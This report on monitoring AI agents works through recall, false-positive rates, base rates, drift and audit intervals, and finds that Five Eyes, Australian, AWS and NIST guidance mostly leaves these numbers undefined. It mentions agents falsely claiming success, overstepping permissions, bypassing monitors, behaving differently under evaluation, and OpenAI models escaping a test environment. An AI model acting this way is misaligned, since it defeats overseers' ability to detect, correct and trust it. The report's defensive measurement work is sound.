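# Continuous monitoring of AI agents: recall, false positives, drift checks and how often to re-test

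## The quantities that describe a monitor of AI agents

An AI agent is a software system in which an AI model, usually a large language model, pursues a goal by taking a series of actions with little or no human direction between them. An agent repairing a program, for example, may read files, edit them, run tests, then report that it has finished. An action is a step that affects something outside the agent: a command, a message, or a tool call, which is a structured request to another program. A run is one task from start to finish and may include dozens of actions. A violation is an action or run that breaks the rules for that agent, whether through error, a user's misuse, an outside attack or the agent's own choice.

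Few organisations can have a person watch every step an agent takes, so they use monitors. A monitor is software, often another AI model, that reads an agent's activity and flags suspected violations. Security guidance commonly calls for continuous monitoring but omits the numbers needed to distinguish a good monitor from a useless one. Most of these numbers are simple ratios, but their combined effects surprise people.

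### What a monitor reads, and what follows a flag

*PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitoring methods, lists what existing monitors use: actions, tool calls, the model's outputs, the reasoning it writes before acting, and its internal activations (the numbers it computes internally). An agent's final message alone is poor evidence of whether it completed the task. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compared agents' closing claims with the state of the systems they had worked on. Agents claimed success in 45–48% of failed runs in some groups of tasks and 3% in another.

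What happens after a flag depends on when the monitor reads the agent's output. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) proposes a check before each tool call that allows the call, sends it for review, or blocks it. Without such a check, a wrong call shows up only in logs, after it has run. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) list similar responses for a model's output as it unfolds: halting it, passing it to a stronger automatic checker, or calling in a human reviewer. Misses and false alarms therefore have different consequences. In *ScopeJudge* (2026), the monitor approves or holds the commands of an agent doing security testing, and a miss is a violation that the agent executes. A false alarm only sends a legitimate command to a person, but enough of them cause approval fatigue, and a tired reviewer may approve everything.

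All of this concerns single violations, but "continuous monitoring" can also mean checking whether the agent or its surroundings have changed. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, makes a related distinction between security monitoring, which looks for attacks and misuse, and functionality monitoring, which checks whether a system continues to work as intended. Success at one job implies little about the other. An agent that starts taking twice as many steps after a software update may break no rule, so a monitor that looks for violations would pass every run. A single theft of passwords among 100,000 runs would not visibly change a weekly average.

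### Four outcomes and the ratios between them

Suppose an organisation's agents carry out 100,000 runs a day, and 1 run in 10,000 is a violation. The monitor flags 90% of the violations and 1% of the harmless runs. These illustrative figures give the following counts on an average day.

| | Violation | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 (true positives) | 1,000 (false positives) | 1,009 |
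| Not flagged | 1 (false negative) | 98,990 (true negatives) | 98,991 |
| Total | 10 | 99,990 | 100,000 |

Recall is the share of real violations that the monitor flags, here 9 of 10, or 90%. The miss rate is one minus recall. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless runs that the monitor flags, here 1,000 of 99,990, or 1%. Recall and the false-positive rate are each calculated within one column of the table, so neither depends on how common violations are. Prevalence is the share of all runs that are violations, here 0.01%. Precision, calculated from the top row, is the share of flags that are real violations, here 9 of 1,009, or about 0.9%.

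These ratios have several names in the literature. Recall is also called sensitivity, detection rate or power. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), another benchmark for monitors, reports a "miss rate" and a "false alarm rate" that match the definitions above. However, some writers use "false alarm rate" for the share of alarms that are false, which is one minus precision. In the example, the false alarm rate is 1% under the definition above and 99.1% under this other one.

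Accuracy, the share of all runs that the monitor sorts correctly, is almost useless here because a monitor that never flags anything would score 99.99%, higher than the 99.0% of the monitor in the table.

### Why rare violations swamp a monitor with false flags

A monitor with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate sounds good, and yet more than 99 of every 100 flags are false. The reason is that harmless runs outnumber violations by about 10,000 to 1, so a small share of the first group is far larger than a large share of the second. Bayes' theorem gives the general rule:

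precision = (recall × prevalence) ÷ (recall × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

Raising recall barely improves precision. With perfect recall, the example would have 10 true flags instead of 9, and precision would rise from 0.9% to 1.0%. For half of the flags to be true at 90% recall, the monitor could raise only 9 false flags among the 99,990 harmless runs. That is a false-positive rate of about 1 in 11,000, roughly 110 times lower than the example's 1%. If a reviewer spends five minutes on each flag, the lower rate would cut daily review time from about 84 hours to an hour and a half.

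The argument comes from computer security. Axelsson applied it to software that looks for break-ins in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999), and a journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, followed in 2000. The base-rate fallacy means judging a test by its error rates while ignoring how rare the condition is. Axelsson imagined a small installation whose computers write 1,000,000 audit records a day and suffer two intrusions, each of which touches 10 records, so prevalence is 2 in 100,000. With perfect recall and a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, about 66% of alarms would be real. With the same false-positive rate and a recall of 0.7, which he thought more realistic, 58% would be real. With a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2% would be real even with perfect recall.

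The precision a monitor needs depends on the person who answers its alarms. Axelsson knew of no experiments with security staff, so he turned to studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and similar plants. Those studies suggested that most people stop trusting an alarm well before half of its signals are false. He concluded that the ability to suppress false alarms limits an intrusion detection system more than the ability to recognise intrusions does.

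Recent work on AI monitors shows the same effect at far higher prevalences. *PreAct-Bench* gives the case of a detector with 90% recall and a 10% false-positive rate. When 8% of items are malicious, only 44% of its flags are correct. In *StepShield*, Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026) tested monitors on 108 runs in which a coding agent departs from its task to do harm and 108 matching clean runs. The best monitor, a language model that judged each step, had a recall of 95.4% and a false-positive rate of 5.6%, which works out to a precision of about 94% on that evenly split test set. *StepShield* projects a precision of about 60% at a prevalence of 8.1%. At the prevalence of 1 in 10,000 used in the earlier example, it would be about 0.17%. The 8% is a rate of malicious requests by users, and the 8.1% is the mix that Felicia and colleagues chose for their larger test set, so neither measures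 how often deployed agents break their rules.

A monitor with low precision can still be useful. The 1,009 flagged runs in the example contain violations at about 90 times the rate of the full 100,000, so they are a much better set to search. Suppose a second checker, also with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, reads only the flagged runs. If its errors were independent of the first monitor's, about 8 true flags and 10 false ones would remain each day, a precision near 45%, but recall over both stages would fall to 81%. Independence is a generous assumption, since two language models may well flag the same harmless run. Still, Axelsson's conclusion applies most strongly where a person must read every alarm, and less where machines can do most of the sifting.

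### Choosing an operating point

Most monitors produce a score, and a threshold determines whether that score raises a flag. Lowering the threshold catches more violations but also flags more harmless runs. The recall and false-positive rate at a given threshold are the monitor's operating point. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false-positive rate across all thresholds. It always includes two useless points, one where the monitor flags nothing and both rates are 0%, and one where it flags everything and both are 100%. Because recall varies with the threshold, a recall figure is meaningless without the false-positive rate at the same threshold. *ScopeJudge* recommends two operating points for different users, one that keeps recall high at low cost and another that raises recall as far as possible before precision drops sharply.

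Axelsson points out that anyone can raise a monitor's recall by adding flags at random, so an improved monitor must do better than that. In *SafetyDrift* (2026), a language model that judged an agent's steps without context detected 52.6% of violations with a false-positive rate of 38.2%. With the context of three steps, it detected 57.9%, but its false-positive rate rose to 47.1%. Adding random flags to the first version until its false-positive rate reached 47.1% would have raised its recall to about 59%, so on these figures the added context did not improve the monitor.

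### A rate needs a unit

"A false-positive rate of 1%" may refer to 1% of harmless actions, 1% of harmless runs or 1% of days without a violation, which have very different consequences. If a monitor checks every action, a run of 50 harmless actions gives it 50 chances to raise a false alarm, so the false-positive rate is generally higher per run than per action. Prevalence is also higher per run. If every run has 50 actions and 1 run in 10,000 contains a single bad one, only 1 action in 500,000 is a violation. Before counting alarms, Axelsson grouped a day's million records into 100,000 events of 10 records each, so a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 meant one false alarm a day, whereas the same rate per record would have meant ten.

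Recall looks particularly high when the unit counted is the day. In the worked example, the agents commit about 10 violations on an average day and the monitor raises about 1,000 flags, so the operator could truthfully report an alarm on practically every day that had a violation. An operator whose monitor flagged 1% of runs at random could report the same.

The unit also determines what counts as a success. Felicia and colleagues tested a monitor built from 847 fixed text patterns. Scored by run, it had a recall of 86.1%, but it also flagged 77.8% of clean runs. In the harmful runs, its first flag came on average five steps before the agent had done anything wrong. Only 23% of the harmful runs it flagged had their first flag at the harmful step or within the three steps after it. An early flag on a harmless line of code in a harmful run counts as a true positive when the monitor is scored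 by run, but as a false alarm when it is scored by step. The run-level score may be good enough for a reviewer who wants to know whether something is wrong somewhere in a run, but it is badly misleading for a system that blocks actions.

### How sure a measured rate is

Every published recall or false-positive rate comes from a sample, and another sample would have given a somewhat different number. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated from the sample by a method whose ranges would contain the true rate in 95% of many repeated samples. Its width depends mainly on the number of cases. The best monitor of Felicia and colleagues flagged 6 of 108 clean runs, which is the 5.6% above. They use the Wilson method, a standard formula for proportions, which gives an interval from about 2.6% to 11.6%. At a prevalence of 8.1%, and with recall held at 95.4%, the precision, estimated at 60%,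 could then be anywhere from roughly 42% to 76%.

A monitor that makes no errors in a test can still have a nonzero error rate. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (2026) reports that its monitor raised no false alarms in 50 harmless dialogues per case study. As a rule of thumb, the upper 95% limit on an event's rate after zero events in n trials is 3 ÷ n, so this result is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to 6%. At 6%, the 99,990 harmless daily runs in the worked example would produce about 6,000 false flags a day. Showing that a monitor meets that example's false-positive rate of 1 in 11,000 would take about 33,000 harmless runs without a false flag. Few published tests of agent monitors are close to that size.

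A confidence interval assumes that the test cases are representative of those the monitor will handle in use, so it does not account for the possibility that they are not. Language models wrote the runs in *StepShield*, and adding more such runs would narrow the interval without making the runs more like real work.

### Three things that can drift

The second job of monitoring is to detect drift, because rates measured earlier may no longer hold. Drift is a lasting change from a baseline, the recorded period or data set that represents normal behaviour. It can occur in the agent's inputs, the agent's behaviour or the monitor's error rates, and each needs a different check.

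Inputs drift when the tasks or data that reach an agent change. *Agentic AI in Healthcare & Medicine* (2026) cites a changing patient population and evolving clinical guidelines as examples. An operator can check for input drift by comparing the statistics of recent inputs with those of the baseline, without knowing whether the agent handled any of them correctly. However, a shift in inputs may be harmless.

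Behaviour drifts when the agent responds differently to the same kind of task. In one example from *Agent Drift* (2026), an agent that checks compliance begins to store intermediate results in its chat history instead of the memory tool meant for them. The paper's 342 cases are theoretical projections, so they illustrate the idea but are not evidence of how often it happens. A fixed set of test tasks helps to distinguish behaviour drift from a change in inputs. If the agent still handles the fixed set as before but its live behaviour has changed, the inputs are the more likely cause.

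*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) uses "drift" in a different sense, to describe agents that overstep their permissions during a task. On tasks where an agent did so at least once, it did so in about 83–86% of repeated attempts. This is a steady rate of violations, which can occur even if nothing has changed since the baseline.

A monitor's error rates can change even if no one changes the monitor. Axelsson discusses a test of intrusion detectors, run for the US defence research agency DARPA, in which recall fell sharply on attacks that were new to the detectors. False alarms did not rise, but he suspected this was only because the test's harmless traffic had stayed the same.

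The number of flags per day is a poor guide to these quantities. If the daily count in the worked example rises from 1,009 to 1,200, the false-positive rate may have risen from 1% to 1.2%, or violations may have risen from 10 a day to about 225. An operator cannot tell from the count alone whether the rise is a nuisance or an emergency. A loss of recall is even harder to see. If recall fell by half, to 45%, the monitor would raise four or five fewer flags a day, while chance alone moves the daily total by about 30 in either direction. An operator can detect such a fall only with cases whose true status is known, and Rao and colleagues list the lack of reliable reference data of this kind among the main barriers to monitoring AI systems in use.

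## The Five Eyes guidance of May 2026 and what its monitoring advice leaves undefined

On 1 May 2026, six cyber security agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) released joint advice on AI agents, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. The United States was represented by the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and each of the other countries by its national cyber security centre. CISA (2026) listed continuous monitoring among the main recommendations in its release notice.

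The agencies wrote the guidance for governments, critical infrastructure operators and industry, and they address developers, vendors and operators of agents separately. Their general advice to organisations is to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, never give them broad or unrestricted access, and consider whether a simpler solution, such as dropping a low-value process, would do instead.

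Most of the monitoring advice is in two lists for vendors and operators, "Monitoring and auditing" with 14 recommendations and "Performance monitoring" with four. Another recommendation, on continuous evaluation, is in the part about deploying agents in stages. The agencies do not specify a recall, a false-positive rate, a drift threshold or an interval between tests anywhere in the document, so operators who want to follow the advice have to set these values themselves.

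| What the agencies recommend | What the operator has to decide |
|---|---|
| Monitor all agent operations, including internal processes | Coverage: the share of activity the monitor really sees |
| Keep comprehensive logs and monitor live behaviour in real time | The longest acceptable detection delay, and how long to keep logs |
| Detect anomalies with rules or behavioural baselines, and trigger alerts or pauses | The baseline period, the threshold, and the recall and false-positive rate at that threshold |
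| Watch for "emerging data drift" | Which statistics to compare, over what period, and how large a change counts |
| Compare active objectives with approved ones to catch "goal drift" | How far an objective may depart from the approved text, and how often the comparison may be wrong |
| Log changes of identity and privilege, and audit "regularly" for drift | The interval between audits |
| Flag discrepancies between stated intentions and observed behaviour | The share of discrepancies the check must catch |
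| Use several independent monitors that cross-check agent reports and logs | The miss rate of the monitors together, and whether one flag is enough |
| Combine human review with automated analysis of logs | The share of runs that people read |
| Conduct "regular" penetration tests and red-team exercises (simulated attacks) | The interval, and the result that counts as a failure |
| Assess regularly whether agents can bypass safeguards, including monitors | The number of attempts, and how many may succeed |
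| Limit the resources an agent can use | The limit |
| Use continuous evaluation to widen or withdraw autonomy | How many runs to examine, and which failure rates trigger each decision |

The remaining items, such as using storage-efficient logs and recording which tools an agent used, depend less on a number.

### What the missing numbers change

The anomaly-detection clause leaves the most undefined. It allows either alerts or pauses, but the two need different operating points. In the worked example above, the monitor would flag about 1,000 harmless runs each day. The operator would have to review those runs if flags triggered alerts, whereas pauses would interrupt legitimate work.

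The guidance comes closest to giving a figure when it advises operators to "monitor all agent operations", which implies 100% coverage. But the agencies acknowledge elsewhere that tools may act outside the system's monitoring boundary, and that the logs of long reasoning chains are large and repetitive. If a monitor covers 80% of an agent's activity and catches 90% of the violations there, it catches 72% of all violations, assuming violations are equally common in the rest. The operator could still truthfully report 90% recall from a test on complete records.

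The effect of using several independent monitors, as the guidance advises, also depends heavily on how the operator combines them. Suppose two monitors each have a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1%, and their errors are independent. If either one can raise a flag, recall rises to 96% and the false-positive rate rises to about 2%. If both must agree, recall falls to 64% and the false-positive rate falls to 0.01%. If the two monitors instead miss exactly the same violations, the second adds no recall under either rule. Buying them from different suppliers doesn't guarantee independence. To check for it, the operator would have to run both on the same known violations and count how many both miss.

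Audits done "regularly" could be weekly or quarterly, and the choice affects how long a permission change goes undetected. If the change happens at a random moment and only an audit reveals it, it goes undetected for half the audit interval on average and the full interval at worst. The average is three or four days with weekly audits and about 45 days with quarterly ones.

The clause on continuous evaluation may matter most, because the agencies tell operators to use the results to decide when to expand an agent's scope and when to roll back its autonomy after failures. Suppose an agent normally fails 2% of its tasks, and its operator checks runs in batches of 50 and withdraws autonomy if a batch contains three or more failures. About 8% of batches would reach that threshold by chance, so an operator who checked one batch a day would withdraw autonomy from an unchanged agent more than twice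 a month. If the failure rate doubled to 4%, only about a third of batches would reach the threshold. Larger batches would improve both figures but delay the decision.

The title "Performance monitoring" is slightly misleading. The agencies introduce the list by saying that degraded or unusual performance could be a sign of compromise, but three of its four items concern the agent's ability to evade security measures or bypass safeguards, and the fourth concerns resource limits. None covers measuring how well the agent does its work. The bypass tests are the closest the document comes to measuring recall, because the safeguards it lists include monitors. An operator who made 200 bypass attempts and counted how many the monitor flagged could estimate recall for deliberate evasion, but recall for ordinary mistakes could be quite different. The agencies ask operators to use the results to validate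 existing controls, and leave them to set the pass mark.

### One word for changes in data, goals and privileges

The lists use "drift" for changes in data, goals and privileges, and each needs a different check. An audit for privilege drift can be exact, because software can compare an agent's current permissions with the approved list without any statistics. The main thing to decide is how often to run it.

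To detect data drift, the input drift described earlier, an operator has to decide how much difference between recent prompts and last month's is ordinary variation, and how often a detector may raise a false alarm when nothing has changed. Although data drift is a change in inputs, the agencies tell operators to look for it in agents' "outputs and behaviour", with user prompts as one item in a longer list of things to watch. An operator who looked only at outputs could mistake a change in the tasks for a change in the agent.

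Checking for goal drift requires judgement. The agencies recommend comparing an agent's active objectives with "approved baseline specifications" before execution. An agent told to reduce a server's downtime might set itself the sub-goal of postponing updates that require a restart. This could be a sensible step towards the approved objective or a departure from it, depending on which updates it postpones and for how long. The agencies give a similar example of an agent that disables security updates to keep a system running. A language model making the comparison would have its own recall and false-positive rate, so it would need testing like any other monitor.

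Neither list explicitly mentions a fall in the monitor's own recall, which is the hardest kind of drift to notice. Repeated bypass tests could reveal it, but only if the operator recorded the results as rates and compared them over time.

### Two operators who both follow the text

Two hypothetical companies, Alder and Birch, use agents to process invoices and supplier contracts. Each has the earlier example's workload of 100,000 runs a day, 10 of which are violations. Both log every action, monitor live behaviour, maintain a behavioural baseline, audit privileges every quarter and hold an annual red-team exercise, so both can pass the same audit checklist.

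Alder's monitor is a language model that compares each action with the agent's permitted scope. Birch's monitor tracks the number of tool calls per run, the volume of data an agent reads and the rate of error messages, and flags any of these that moves outside its usual range. Approving one payment beyond the agent's authority takes about as many tool calls as approving a legitimate one, so Birch's monitor tends to miss the violation. The agencies recommend "rules or behavioural baselines", and either design satisfies that wording. Suppose Alder's recall is 95% and Birch's is 20%, both with a false-positive rate of 1%.

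| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Violations caught per day | 9.5 | 2 |
| Violations missed per day | 0.5 | 8 |
| Violations missed per year | about 180 | about 2,900 |
| Total flags per day | about 1,009 | about 1,002 |

Birch misses 16 times as many violations as the other company, yet both companies get almost the same number of flags per day, and both can point to real violations that their monitors caught.

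A small test would distinguish Alder's monitor from Birch's. An assessor could insert records of 10 known violations into each company's logs and count how many are flagged, with seven or more as a pass. If detections are independent, Birch would pass about once in 1,000 such tests, and Alder would fail about as rarely. Measuring recall precisely is harder, because distinguishing 95% from 90% with reasonable confidence would take roughly 200 to 300 cases that resemble real violations. But a company that already runs red-team exercises could easily run the first test, and the agencies could have asked for it without setting a minimum recall.

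### The later Australian texts

The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) returned to the subject in a note of 24 July, after several OpenAI models got out of their test environment while the company was testing their hacking ability. The models did so partly by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw, and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Directorate stressed that OpenAI had intentionally switched off safeguards for the test. It recommended "continuously monitoring" agents' behaviour, decisions and tool use, with "regular" red teaming, and said that autonomy should grow only as confidence and assurance measures mature. It gave no figures for any of these and referred readers to the May guidance.

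Australia's own civil service has firmer obligations. In June 2026, the Digital Transformation Agency (2026), which sets technology standards for the Australian government, announced an addendum on agents to its existing AI standard. Under criterion AGT.8.1, government agencies "must" continuously monitor individual agents and their interaction with their environment, but the criterion lists only what this "may include", such as goal drift, unexpected behaviour and compliance with permissions. Under criterion AGT.8.2, agencies "should" also set up a "control tower", a central layer for overseeing all their agents. Neither criterion specifies an error rate or an interval.

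The parent standard, which still applies, goes a little further. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 38* requires agencies to monitor performance and AI drift "as per pre-defined metrics", and to monitor the system as specified in its operating procedures. An agency must therefore choose its measures before monitoring starts, which at least gives an auditor something to check. The statement also lists "error rates", but as a measure of the AI system's reliability. Similarly, the Digital Transformation Agency suggests precision and recall in the addendum's evaluation criteria, for scoring an agent's answers against known correct ones. An agency could report any of these figures without knowing what its monitor misses.

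### Amazon's baseline of two to four weeks

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, publishes more specific advice for customers who build agents. *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* recommends spending two to four weeks recording a baseline of measures such as how often an agent uses each tool, completes its task or hands over to a person. It then recommends updating the baseline on a rolling basis, weekly for agents under active development and monthly or less often for stable ones. AWS also distinguishes data drift from concept drift, a change in the relation between inputs and outputs, and from performance drift, a decline in output quality. It warns that confusing them leads to the wrong repair.

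A two-week baseline is short for some purposes. It contains each weekday only twice and may miss the end of the month, when an agent that handles invoices is likely to be busiest. It also contains little information about rare violations. An agent with 500 runs a day would complete 7,000 in two weeks, and if 1 run in 10,000 is a violation, there is about an even chance that the baseline includes none. The customer can use the baseline to learn what normal activity looks like, but not to estimate what share of violations would show up as departures from it.

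Rolling updates to the baseline can also hide a gradual decline. AWS recommends them because an agent's normal behaviour changes, and a baseline frozen at deployment would eventually make every day look anomalous. But if an agent's rate of failed tasks grows by 2% of its current value each week, it will be about two-thirds higher after half a year, even though no week differed much from the one before. AWS's *AGENTOPS06-BP02 Evaluate and track ongoing agent performance* offers a partial remedy, which is to raise alerts on persistent negative trends. Keeping the original baseline alongside the rolling one would be another.

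AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP02 Establish proactive anomaly detection for agent cost patterns* recommends a warning when costs are two standard deviations from the baseline and a critical alert at three, plus separate alarms when, for example, an agent calls tools at three times its baseline rate. If a cost measure followed a normal distribution and the customer checked it every hour for high values, the two-deviation limit would produce about 16 false warnings a month and the three-deviation limit about one false critical alert. Real costs probably have more extreme values than a normal distribution, so the true figures would be higher, and a customer with 100 agents would get 100 times as many false alarms.

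AWS leaves the security threshold to the customer. *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment* sets a goal of isolating a misbehaving agent "within minutes of detection" and testing the isolation procedure quarterly. Time before detection doesn't count, so a team could meet the target even if the agent had gone unnoticed for a month. The document warns that monitoring without a baseline produces excessive false positives or missed detections, but it states no acceptable rate for either. AWS comes closest to asking for one in its guidance on input checks, which tells customers to establish detection rates for prompt injection (hidden instructions in material that an agent reads) and "false positive thresholds" as baseline security metrics. Together, these two metrics would define an operating point for at least that kind of attack.

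AWS is also more specific than the Five Eyes agencies about what "regularly" means. *AGENTSEC03-BP04 Regular permission audits and access reviews* recommends an immediate alert when an agent's permissions change and a weekly review of automated findings. *AGENTSEC09-BP03 Implement continuous security validation with automated remediation* ties repeat security tests to events such as a new tool, a changed prompt or a wider permission. AWS has an interest in frequent testing because it sells the services that carry out much of this work, but a rule of this kind is easy to audit whoever supplies the tools.

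### How far the agencies' caution answers the complaint

The Five Eyes agencies have a serious reason for giving no figures. They say methods for evaluating the security of agents are still evolving, can be sensitive to small changes in wording, and only partly capture real conditions, which makes reliable validation "nearly impossible". A required recall of 95% might therefore mean little, because an operator could reach it on an easy test set. It would also suit some organisations badly, since an agent that drafts meeting notes doesn't need the same monitor as one that changes bank details.

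The agencies advise organisations to rely less on detection. Until methods and standards mature, they write, organisations should assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and should prioritise resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency. Suppose that Birch's agents can only draft payments for a person to approve, so a missed violation costs $100 on average. Alder's agents can send money themselves, and a missed violation costs $10,000. Birch would lose $800 a day and Alder $5,000, even though Alder's monitor is far better. For the low-risk tasks the agencies have in mind, limiting what an agent can do may well protect an organisation more than improving its monitor.

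This is a good reason not to set one minimum recall for every organisation, but a weaker reason not to ask each operator to measure its own monitor and report the result. The operator can state how uncertain the measurement is and describe the test. The agencies also warn that agents may behave differently under evaluation, but an assessor can test a monitor on records of past violations, where no agent is present to notice the test. The rest of the advice also depends on measurement. If reliable validation is nearly impossible, it is hard to see how an operator could use continuous evaluation to decide that an agent should have more autonomy.

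Containment and reversibility also depend on detection. The models in OpenAI's test escaped through a previously unknown flaw, and once containment has failed, the damage depends partly on how soon someone notices. Those were highly capable models with safeguards switched off, so the case is weak evidence of how often an ordinary office agent would escape. Reversibility depends on detection because backups expire. A company that keeps backups for 30 days can restore a deleted record only if it discovers the deletion within that time. If quarterly audits were its only check, it would discover about two-thirds of such deletions too late.

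## How NIST defines continuous monitoring, and where it does set error rates

People in US government computer security used the phrase "continuous monitoring" long before AI agents existed. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes security standards for federal agencies, defined it in Special Publication 800-137, *Information Security Continuous Monitoring (ISCM) for Federal Information Systems and Organizations* (Dempsey, Chawla and colleagues, 2011), as "maintaining ongoing awareness of information security, vulnerabilities, and threats" to support decisions about risk. In a footnote, NIST adds that "continuous" means at a frequency "sufficient to support risk-based security decisions", and that data are collected at discrete intervals, however frequently.

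### A frequency that depends on the decision

Under this definition, a weekly check can count as continuous. Suppose an agency scans its servers for missing security updates every Thursday night and decides every Friday which servers to repair. Hourly scans would add little to the Friday decision, so the weekly scan is sufficient. But if an AI agent can send payments, the decision may be whether to stop a payment before it leaves, which requires a check before each payment.

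To judge whether monitoring is continuous in NIST's sense, an auditor therefore needs to know the interval, which decision the monitoring supports, and how soon the person making that decision needs the result. An organisation that states neither the decision nor the deadline can call almost any interval continuous.

US law at the time was stricter than the 2011 definition. Dempsey and colleagues explain that the Federal Information Security Management Act of 2002 required agencies to assess their security controls at a frequency appropriate to the risk, "but no less than annually". Nothing in the definition prevents a rule for AI agents from also combining a judgement about risk with a fixed minimum.

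Route Fifty's *Help is available for effective continuous monitoring* (2012) called fully continuous monitoring an ideal that organisations were unlikely to reach, because scanning every aspect of a system in real time is so complex. The Department of Homeland Security instead concentrated on a set of high-priority controls.

In the older definition, Dempsey and colleagues are mainly concerned with whether security controls, such as access limits and backups, still work. The Five Eyes agencies mostly want operators to watch the agents. NIST's glossary entry for *information security continuous monitoring (ISCM)* covers both ideas. It repeats the 2011 definition, then adds a second sense that includes using automated tools to track the actions of anyone suspected of misusing a system.

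The older sense is still useful for AI agents, because a monitor is itself a security control. NIST considers a control effective to the extent that it is correctly implemented, operates as intended and produces the desired outcome. The monitor at Birch, the hypothetical company, caught 20% of violations, so it could meet the first two conditions but would fail the third. Any organisation that applied SP 800-137 seriously to its agent monitor would have to find out what share of violations the monitor catches, even though Dempsey and colleagues set no minimum.

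### What practitioners told NIST in 2025

In April and May 2025, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three online workshops on monitoring AI systems after deployment. Rao and colleagues combined the results with a review of 87 papers in a report of March 2026, NIST AI 800-4. The workshops had 33 attendees from federal agencies, 26 invited outside experts and 157 people from a NIST consortium on AI. (Rao and colleagues put the total at over 250, although these figures add up to 216.)

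They sorted what they heard and read into six categories. Two are functionality and security monitoring, described earlier. Operational monitoring covers whether the infrastructure delivers consistent service, human factors monitoring covers how people interact with the system, and compliance monitoring covers laws and policies. The sixth covers large-scale impacts on society.

Attendees raised several problems that explain why numbers are so scarce, including the absence of trusted standards for methods and tools. One attendee described "a lack of standards to monitor post-deployment monitoring against", and another said it was often unclear what to monitor and how. Without a standard, two suppliers can both report a recall of 90% even though they tested different kinds of violation and counted them in different units.

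Attendees also wanted performance baselines and "deviation thresholds", meaning the amount of change that should trigger a review or repair. Choosing a threshold is hard without knowing how much results vary by chance. Suppose an agent completes 90% of its tasks on average, and its operator tests it on 100 fresh tasks every week. If the operator investigates whenever the score falls by four percentage points or more from the week before, an unchanged agent will trigger an investigation about one week in five. A threshold of 10 points would reduce this to about one week in 80, but the operator would miss many real declines.

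This choice requires a measure of uncertainty, which one attendee called "extremely important and underappreciated, in fact, ignored". The problem is worse for agents than for most software, because an agent may produce different results each time it runs the same task. An operator who runs each test task once can't tell whether a new failure comes from a change in the agent or from this ordinary variation.

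Attendees also raised the shortage of ground truth, meaning cases whose status is known. According to research that Rao and colleagues cite, such labels are often delayed, costly or unavailable after deployment. This affects recall much more than precision. Reviewers find out which flags are real when they read them, so an operator learns the monitor's precision during normal work. But nobody normally reads the runs that the monitor passed, which include the violations it missed.

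Attendees asked "Does continuous really mean continuous?" and "How often should we be re-evaluating?" According to the 2011 footnote, no data collection is literally continuous. There is no agreed answer to the second question. Attendees also asked whether the calendar, events such as a software update, or both should determine when to test again, and Rao and colleagues list these among the open questions.

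AI 800-4 documents challenges and prescribes nothing, as its introduction makes clear. Its evidence is also limited, because the quotations are anonymous and come from notes. Each one shows that somebody raised a problem but rarely shows how many others agreed. The literature review stopped in June 2025, before many of the tests of agent monitors described above. Those tests weaken any claim that nobody can measure a monitor's error rates, but they use different test sets and units, so the complaint about standards still holds.

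### Where current rules leave the numbers blank

NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, includes a control for continuous monitoring called CA-7. Its text, reproduced in *CA-7 Continuous Monitoring*, sets no numbers. Each organisation must decide which metrics to monitor and how often, and must report the security and privacy status of its system at an "organization-defined frequency". NIST comments that different types of controls may need different frequencies.

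CA-7 therefore sets neither an interval nor an error rate. But an organisation that adopts it must write down an interval, and an auditor can then check whether the organisation kept to it. The organisation could include recall among its metrics, though CA-7 doesn't require it.

An overlay is a version of the catalogue adapted to a particular technology or setting, such as AI agents. NIST notes that an overlay can set values that the general text leaves open, and it began work on overlays for AI in 2025. In *Learn about the New NIST SP 800-53 Control Overlays*, a set of slides for a public event that September, Pillitteri and Vassilev (2025) listed "actionable and measurable guidance" among the needs and observed that guidelines are often very high-level.

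NIST plans one overlay for single agents and another for systems of several agents. At the start of December 2026, the project page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2026), had no draft of either. The only draft content was a January outline for predictive AI, which makes forecasts or classifications. NIST changed the project's title in October after an executive order told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so the new title does not indicate how capable the systems are.

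Two broader rules also require monitoring without setting an interval or an error rate. The US Office of Management and Budget's 2025 memorandum M-25-21 requires federal agencies to test the AI uses it classes as high-impact and to have people review them periodically. Article 72 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life, following a written plan and in proportion to the risks. That plan would be an obvious place for a company to state its own interval and error rate.

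The most recent US advice directly addresses the testing of monitors. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, published in October 2026, lists ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. One is to monitor for unexpected activity and another is to "validate and secure" the monitors. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* , the agencies want operators to define each agent's permitted scope, attack their own monitors in exercises, and confirm that monitors work before restarting agents after an incident. An operator who follows this advice will have a definition of a violation and a set of known attempts, which are most of what is needed to calculate recall.

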